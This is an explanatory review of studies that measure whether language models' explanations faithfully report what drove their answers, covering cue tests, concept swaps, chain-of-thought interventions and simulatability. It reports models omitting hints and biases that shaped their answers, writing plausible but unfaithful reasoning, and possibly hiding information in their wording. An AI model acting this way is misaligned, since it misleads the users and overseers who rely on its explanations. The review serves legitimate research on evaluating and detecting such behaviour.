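The researchers also defined a metric as α-gameable if a model can score α when what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what influenced its predictions. They proved that the original counterfactual test is 1-gameable, so such a model can get a perfect score. The correlational test is at most 0-gameable and F-AUROC at most 0.5-gameable, which are the scores for explanations that carry no information. These two limits rule out high scores from tricks such as repeating the input, but they don't cover explanations that mention the right words and give false reasons.

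Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and every metric rose with accuracy on the task. Even the large models had clear failures. For example, Qwen2.5-72B classified a description of an older man sweeping the ground beside a building as neutral towards "An older man is outdoors" with near certainty. Inserting "greyish" before "building" raised the probability of entailment from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the model's explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

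Siegel and colleagues caution against concluding from the trend that models are becoming more honest about their reasoning. On commonsense tasks, the reasons people find plausible often lead to the right answer, so a model that solves the task sensibly and has learned to write plausible explanations will score well even if it has no access to its own reasoning. The trend may not hold when the real reason is one people would disapprove of. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also criticises random insertions for producing unnatural text. The 2025 study tried to limit this problem by keeping only the 5% of insertions that a language model judged most natural.

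### Changing a whole concept

Explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a candidate's age, rather than single words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. They then swapped only the candidates' genders. If gender had played no part, the model would have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

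To turn this into a general test, Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and to write versions in which one concept changed or disappeared. They then compared two quantities:

- **Causal effect:** how much changing the concept alters the distribution of the model's answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
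- **Explanation-implied effect:** how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question. Because questions contain few concepts and each estimate comes from only 50 responses, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts and questions to reduce noise.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say which man is generally incompetent, or that this is undetermined. Each cell in the table gives a concept's causal effect, followed by the share of explanations that cite the concept.

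| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous without it, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity, and that the explanations left this out.

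The table also shows how a model can score well without being faithful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained their answers in almost the same way, citing what the men were doing and ignoring everything else. GPT-3.5 got a high score because the men's actions happened to influence its answer. A model that always cites whatever people would consider relevant will score well whenever its decisions are sensible. Claude's score means even less, because all three of its effects round to 0.03, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between them.

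On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. GPT-3.5 seems more faithful than the two more capable models, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the social bias questions), so this is weak evidence against the scaling trend.

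The individual cases are more informative than the scores. One medical question was about the long-term treatment of a young woman with signs of anorexia. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises two objections to this method. Changing one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter only in combination, such as the two years in the bridge example. Changing a concept independently of the others can also create impossible cases. When the paper's researchers applied the method to breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

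### Planting a cue in the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a cue to the prompt that favoured one answer, then checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. They supplied the influence themselves, whereas all the tests so far have to discover what influences a model. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A. A third version used questions about social stereotypes, with weak evidence that the model could cite to justify a biased choice.

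*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option favoured by the order of the answers, but never mentioned the order in their chains of thought. When the order favoured a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed reasoning to support it. This result damaged the credibility of chains of thought more than a poor explanation written afterwards would have, because a chain of thought is supposed to show how the model reached its answer.

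Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise such a cue as an influence, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. This may excuse the omission, but the explanation is still unfaithful and misleads a reader who doesn't know about the cue.

Later studies applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that these models also leave out hints they have used. But reasoning models mention cues more often than earlier models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), when a cue changed the answer to a multiple-choice question, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's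 non-reasoning model. The paper also found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes explanations less faithful.

How often a model acknowledges a hint that influenced it depends heavily on the kind of hint, so a single faithfulness score for the model would conceal these differences. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged pressure to be consistent in only 34.2% of the cases where it had influenced them. The average was 73.8% for hints that exposed the grading and 72.9% for hints that offered improperly obtained information. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grading hints but only 24.2% of those that appealed to its tendency to agree with the user.

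It also matters which text the researchers examine. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, which many products hide or shorten, and then an answer with its own explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its chain of thought | 55.4% |
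| In both texts | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A user who read only the answer would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. In most of the other cases, the model had written down the information and then left it out of the explanation meant for the user.

Cue tests have the same loophole as the original word-insertion test. They score only cases where the cue changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every cue would score 100% even if it couldn't tell which ones had influenced it. Another problem is that if simple cues no longer sway a strong model, its explanations have no such influence to omit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a vanishing signal and gives it as a reason to measure an observer's gain in accuracy instead.

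Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that, in maths problems with several steps, models frequently write flawed steps but still reach the correct answer by using memorised knowledge.

### Whether the answer depends on the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes four ways to do this: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, rewording the beginning, or replacing all of the reasoning with dots. If the inserted mistake is 1 × 2 × 3 = 8 and the model still answers 6, its answer did not depend on that text.

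Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this property causal faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text correctly describes the reasons for the answer. An explanation written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness.

Whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought is a separate question from whether the chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached that answer. On easy questions, a model may not need to write out its reasoning, so it can ignore an inserted mistake even if its original reasoning was accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that inserting mistakes can't distinguish this case from unfaithfulness. An answer can also depend on the text for reasons a reader wouldn't guess. The sentence templates in e-SNLI already let a network infer the label from the form of an explanation, and a model could in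 principle learn to hide information in its choice of words.

### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they change some text and check only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model can pass even if its answers and explanations come from entirely different processes, perhaps with no shared parameters. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models whose normal behaviour conceals something else. A model could also use the same parameters for its answers and explanations and still contradict itself.

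Siegel and colleagues (2024) reply that changing an input does reveal something about the process. If inserting a word shifts the model's probabilities, the model's computation depends on that word in that context. A test can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence without knowledge of the parameters involved.

This reply is convincing when an explanation fails a test, but much less so when one passes. Swapping the genders of the two nurses changed which candidate GPT-3.5 preferred, so gender affected the choice regardless of what happened inside the model, and the explanations did not mention it. Now suppose inserting "reportedly" shifts the probabilities for the bridge claim, and the explanation is that the word makes the claim uncertain. The test confirms that the word mattered, but not whether the model treated the claim as uncertain or merely reacted to a word that often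 occurs in claims with a particular label. Parcalabescu and Frank are therefore right that passing these tests does not establish faithfulness, but failing one can still be good evidence of an omission.

### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, follows the same idea as the masking test by Wiegreffe and colleagues. It uses SHAP to calculate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to each word of the explanation. It then combines the contributions to the explanation into one set and measures how closely that set matches the one for the answer. The score is high if "1932" and "1934" contribute most to both the label "refuted" and the rationale, and low if the label depends on the years but the rationale depends mainly on "bridge".

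This method gives a score for each explanation, works on any task, and doesn't require anyone to decide whether an explanation mentions something. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to 11 open models on five tasks. Models tuned for chat were more self-consistent than their base versions, and self-consistency had no clear relationship with model size.

But the comparison covers only which words mattered, not how the model used them. The false rationale "1932 and 1934 are the same year" could score well because it depends on the same two words as a correct label. A faithful rationale such as "A bridge opens only once" could score badly because its wording depends on the word "bridge", even if that word had no effect on the label.

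CC-SHAP is also more like the earlier tests than its description suggests. Like word insertion, it treats the model as a black box, because SHAP needs only the model's output probabilities for partly masked inputs. Its estimate is also rough, because for an input of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) it samples only 41 of about a million possible combinations of masked tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency and a small step towards measuring faithfulness, and they don't claim that it escapes their own objection.

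### Intervening on internal states

A test would have to compare the process that produces the label with the process that produces the explanation to answer the objection fully. One technique for this is activation patching, in which researchers copy some of a model's internal numbers from one run into another and measure the effect on the output. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) uses it to study explanations.

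In the bridge example, a researcher could run the model on the claim with 1932, which it labels refuted, and on the claim with 1934, which it labels supported. Copying the internal state at the position of the year from the first run into the second might change the second label to refuted, which would show that the label depends on information in that state. The researcher could then make the same change while the model writes its rationale. If the label changes but the model still writes that the years match, the label and rationale depend on different information, and the rationale is unfaithful in this respect. If both change, they share at least one cause inside the model, which could not be established by comparing outputs alone.

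The usefulness of such a test depends on where the researcher intervenes. Copying the numbers that represent the year before they enter the first layer has the same effect as changing the word in the claim, so this adds nothing to an ordinary input test. Copying a state from a late layer may change the label directly without affecting the steps that led to it.

Even a well-placed intervention doesn't show what the copied state represents, an objection Šekrst and Geld raised about natural language autoencoders. The state might represent the year, a mismatch between two years, or just a leaning towards "refuted", and the rationale "the years differ" is accurate in only some of these cases.

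Siegel and colleagues (2024) add that looking inside a model does not make a test reliable. They cite contrast-consistent search, a method meant to detect from a model's internal states whether the model "knows" a statement is true. Later research showed that the method often detected features unrelated to knowledge. They suggest combining internal tests with tests of inputs and outputs, so that the weaknesses of one kind are less likely to go unnoticed.

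Parcalabescu and Frank point out that an answer and its explanation are different texts, so the computations behind them will never be identical. Researchers have not yet agreed how much those computations may differ before the explanation stops being faithful, and no combination of tests can settle that question.

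## Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

A good explanation should make a model easier to predict. If the bridge rationale leads an observer to expect that the classifier compares dates, and it does, the observer will correctly predict more of its labels on other claims. Simulatability tests measure how much more accurately an observer, either a person or another model, predicts a model's outputs with its explanations than without them. These tests don't require deciding how similar the computations behind a label and its explanation must be.

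The gain is therefore relevant to faithfulness. It is also relevant to usefulness, because people who can predict a model know better when to rely on it. But an explanation can be faithful without helping people predict the model, as a printout of the model's parameters would be.

### Tests with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates. In forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples of a classifier's predictions and then predicted its labels for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its predicted label and predicted the label for an edited version. Earlier studies had flaws that could make explanations look better than they were, so Hase and Bansal added four controls:

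- The explained examples were different from the test inputs, because an explanation of a test input often gives away its label.
- Students first made their predictions without explanations, which provided a baseline.
- The classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct label.
- Students had to answer every question. Otherwise, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs would have an advantage.

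LIME gives each feature a weight. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a word, that almost guarantees the label. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the label. The fifth method combines the other four. The classifiers either labelled film reviews as positive or negative or predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000.

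The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with significant results in bold. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
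| Combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The benefits are therefore unproven, but the margins of error are around 10 points either way, so moderate benefits remain possible. The gains from Yin and Neubig's contrastive highlights were also small in a similar test.

One film review shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" almost guaranteed a positive label, which implies nothing about a review without that word. The students had what Ignatiev and colleagues call a "why" explanation but needed a "why not" explanation.

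The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate student predictions of the model's behaviour.

### When the explanation gives away the label

Free-text rationales create a further problem because they often give away the label. An observer who reads "It cannot have opened in 1932" can easily guess "refuted", whether or not the reason is good. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They trained a T5 model as the observer to predict another model's output from the input, the explanation or both. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

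Leakage is not a fault in itself, since a good reason for a label usually points to that label. Hase and colleagues therefore kept the leaking explanations but stopped them from dominating the score. For each explanation, they calculated

gain = [1 if the observer is right with the input and explanation, otherwise 0] − [1 if it is right with the input alone, otherwise 0].

They then averaged the gains separately for non-leaking explanations (LAS₀) and leaking ones (LAS₁), and gave both groups equal weight:

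LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose 90% of a model's explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 14 points, while the other 10% lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 10 = 11.6 points, but the LAS is ½ (14 − 10) = 2 points.

The table compares human explanations with those from four systems, all based on T5. "Accuracy" is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation.

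| Source of explanations | Commonsense: accuracy | Commonsense: LAS | NLI: accuracy | NLI: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| One network, explains without using its label | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| One network, explains its label | 92.3% | −1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| Two networks, explain then predict | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Two networks, one explanation for every possible label | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

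On commonsense questions, explanations from the single network that explained its own label gave the observer higher accuracy than human explanations did, but the network's LAS score was slightly negative. Without the correction for label leakage, it would have ranked first.

The correction makes the score less precise. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, so a few unusual cases can change it considerably. For NLI, the margin of error for the single network that explained its label was 4.1 points, almost as large as the score.

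Systems that wrote explanations for a given label scored higher than those that wrote them without one. The higher scores do not mean their explanations are more faithful, because an explanation written to support "refuted" will help an observer guess "refuted" regardless of what led the model to that label.

Three of the researchers also acted as the observer in 600 cases. Their results correlated with T5's at 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked the answer, but only at 0.29 for whether it helped. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality did not correlate with the LAS scores. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, so asking people which explanations they like may favour those that just repeat the answer.

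### Predicting answers to related questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) made leakage less of a problem by having observers predict a model's answers to questions other than the one it had explained. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Observers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using common sense to fill any gaps. The researchers discarded the questions that had no implied answer.

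They calculated two scores from the remaining questions. Precision is the share of these questions on which the model's answer matched the observer's prediction. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, so it is higher when an explanation applies to a wider variety of inputs.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. An observer would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, yet it led to a wrong prediction of GPT-4's second answer.

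On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On a task in which the models picked the better of two responses to a user, precision was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the observer. Whether the model explained before or after answering made no clear difference.

Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, with a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings were noisy but not random. The precision scores were noisy too, because each score on StrategyQA was based on about six usable questions, and the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that training models to write explanations people like will make those explanations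 more predictive.

Chen and colleagues consider these precision scores low, but the scores are hard to judge because the study did not measure how well observers could predict the model's answers without an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also objects that some of the questions test knowledge instead of reasoning. In one case, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

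### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing baseline and varied how the related questions were made. Three sets of questions came from language models, and the other four drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being truthful and giving as much information as necessary.

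In the human study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers for 50 StrategyQA items, each with seven variants. They guessed first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| Related question | Example of the change | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip | From the king of France to a president, on the supposition that there is no king | 36% | 40% |
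| Lexical substitution | From "a car" to "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | From "all birds" to "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Contextualisation | Adding that a possible pet is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3-70B | – | 58% | 58% |

Overall accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and some of that gain could come from seeing the question a second time. Average confidence, on a 1-to-5 scale, rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. These figures suggest that the explanations mainly made people surer of predictions that were hardly better, although Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helpful.

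The written comments help explain why. People predicted well when the new question matched a criterion in the explanation and badly when it changed a condition the explanation did not cover. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One person reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police work dangerous.

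Language models used as observers gained far more. For explanations written after the answer, the average gain was 0.315 (31.5 percentage points) with a weaker judge and 0.156 with a stronger one. For chains of thought, it was 0.302 and 0.149. The stronger judge had less to gain because it predicted more answers correctly without help.

The gap between people and models may partly reflect the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, and this seems to have counted as an error, because the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 0.405 on the contextualised yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would give about 0.5. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by making a judge guess more often. The judges' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so their gains are a poor guide to how much a person would benefit.

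### Observers that already know the answer

A language model may predict another model well simply because both learned from similar text. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave observers only a task description and the label names, with no examples of the classifier's predictions. On several datasets, the observers still predicted more than 70% of its labels.

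This is surprising because the classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs. An observer that always chose the correct label would score only 50%. To reach 70%, an observer must also give the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors. Presumably the same ambiguous texts mislead both models. Adding explanations changed the observers' predictions very little, except on texts with easily confused labels such as anger and annoyance.

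One possible solution is to replace the label names with codes, so the observer must work out what each code means from the explanations and examples. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards leakage. Their dummy explanations, which only named the label behind each code (for example, linking Class_0 to "surgeon"), beat every real method of the same type but revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. The observers were models with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason in writing, so stronger ones might make better use of real explanations.

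### Normalised simulatability gain

The faithfulness score in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have removed 30% of the errors, after subtracting any new ones they caused. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that explanations made the predictions worse.

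The study covered 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of the seven datasets consist of records, such as patients' medical details, turned into text. The two records in a pair differ in at most two features, and both come from real data, which avoids impossible combinations of features. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about who should die in a road accident. Five smaller language models acted as observers.

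NSG was positive for every model, ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but most were avoidable. An observer that knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the model's explanations.

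Average NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where some models, including Gemma 3 12B (−30.4%), had significantly negative NSG.

In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Each model answered each question only once, so the reversal could be random, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here. If the reversal was not random, the stated principle cannot be the whole reason for GPT-5.2's choice.

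All five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and 6% to 9% for the proprietary ones listed. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. That may be too strong, because the definition doesn't require any observer to have been right without the explanation. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

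### Comparing a model's explanation with another model's

An explanation might help an observer even if it reveals nothing specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Share of the gain that remains |
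|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations had a small but consistent advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. A related question described someone with more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given its own explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

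*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have privileged access to information about themselves, but its result may have a simpler cause. If GPT-5.2 learned in training that new employees often leave, it might use that belief to make the prediction and again to write the explanation, without observing its own decision process. The explanation could still name the right factor, so it might be faithful without being introspective. This would also make the result easier to reconcile with that of Karvonen and colleagues, whose two small models predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own.

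About 90% of the gain did not depend on the explanation's source, which is the more important result for judging the headline figures. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar but weaker pattern with 1,204 pairs of reading questions, each pair about a single passage. Chains of thought from three small models raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at predicting the models' answers by 18 to 24 points. Llama 3's chains of thought raised it by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers.

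In one of their examples, a chain of thought mentioned that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. From this, the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer to a question about when the Eastern office was founded. The reasoning helped by pointing out a fact about the passage, and that fact would help to predict the behaviour of any model that read the passage carefully.

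In the same study, explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. A template that named the most influential sentence added 10 to 17, but one that named the most influential word added almost nothing. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. However, chains of thought are not always more predictive than explanations written for the user. For the Qwen 3 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations were more predictive, although the reasoning traces were about five times as long.

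### Why the recent results look kinder

Framing explains part of the contrast with earlier studies. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, observers with explanations predicted 70% to 82% of answers correctly, while Chen and colleagues reported 77% to 84% on StrategyQA and called it low. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but Chen and colleagues judged their result against perfect prediction, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the improvement over having no explanation. Normalising also makes that gain look larger, since an improvement of 10 percentage points becomes an NSG of about 35%.

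The tests also measure different things. Atanasova and colleagues searched for an insertion that would expose an unfaithful explanation, and Turpin and colleagues planted cues that models would be unlikely to mention. NSG is an average over ordinary inputs, so an explanation that names the main factor and omits two others can still score well. Both kinds of result can be correct for the same model, because its explanations may be informative most of the time but leave out gender when gender decides the answer.

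NSG also depends on the type of input. A patient record has a handful of named features, so an explanation that lists the important ones suits it well. On ordinary text, tested with questions about social bias, NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

Finally, the explanations reduced the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. Without explanations, the five observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. Any convincing case for the original answer could persuade an observer to expect it again, even if the explanation identifies the wrong feature. That would help explain why other models' explanations worked nearly as well. The two strongest observers made fewer of these errors without explanations and gained only about 5 points from them, compared with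 11 or 12 for the others.

### From prediction to faithfulness

Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer is a person. Hong and Roth, by contrast, stress that their gains do not show that explanations are faithful. They are right to be cautious, because an explanation can predict behaviour without describing its cause.

Suppose the bridge classifier ignores the evidence and relies on memorised opening dates, but its rationales always compare the years in the claim and the evidence. An observer who believes the rationales will correctly predict the classifier's label whenever the evidence agrees with the memorised dates. If they agree for 95 of 100 related claims, and the observer could predict 70 of the labels without the rationales, NSG is (0.95 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.83. The rationales would score far higher than any in the study, even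 though they are wrong about how the classifier works.

The score is so high because comparing dates and remembering them lead to the same label on most real claims. Only the five claims where the evidence conflicts with memory could expose the error, and they barely change the average. Drawing related questions from real data keeps them realistic but also tends to preserve such coincidences. Changing one or two features at a time helps when the possible causes are separate features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, but not when the same feature could matter for two different reasons.

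A failed prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is false either. GPT-4 may really have reasoned about religion and pork when it answered the BLT question, but also have assumed that shops in a large city sell pork belly. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than false, and the observer would have been wrong to think that nothing else affected the model's answers.

Simulatability is therefore better evidence when researchers choose inputs on which rival explanations imply different answers. In the bridge example, researchers would alter the evidence, as in the mirrored pairs of Schuster and colleagues, so that an observer who trusts a false rationale mispredicts the model's answer.

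## Whether explanations help people make decisions

A fact-checker who reads the bridge rationale needs to decide whether to accept the classifier's label, and rarely needs to predict its next one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats verifiability, or how well a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, as a separate property of an explanation. An explanation could make a model easy to predict but leave readers unable to spot its mistakes.

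### Liking, trusting, deciding and learning

Researchers measure the benefit of an explanation by asking people how much they like it or trust the model, by counting the correct decisions people make with the model's help, or occasionally by testing people again without that help. An explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on another, but researchers often treat a good result on one as a sign of success on the others.

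In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people rated how well an AI system had justified its answers, on a scale of 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so these ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a system's output. More trust isn't always better. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied people who received an AI system's advice on choosing exercises. Those who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, made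 more correct choices (a correlation of 0.26) but also followed more of its wrong advice (0.22). How much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal et al., 2024) defines the goal as appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's correct predictions and rejecting its incorrect ones. A sound explanation can reassure someone who doubts a correct prediction, and one that is illogical or conflicts with what the reader knows can expose an incorrect prediction. Explanations help in this way only if incorrect predictions tend to come with worse explanations, and language models can write plausible explanations for both correct and incorrect predictions.

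A study that reports only overall accuracy can miss the problem. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and people accept its right answers at rate r and its wrong answers at rate w. If there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w).

A persuasive but uninformative explanation might raise both r and w by the same amount, d. Accuracy then changes by (2a − 1) · d. If the model is right 80% of the time, 10 extra points of acceptance add 6 points of accuracy, even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

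Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy. They found that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than people working alone, and still more accurate than people working with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI scored 87% alone. Almost anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

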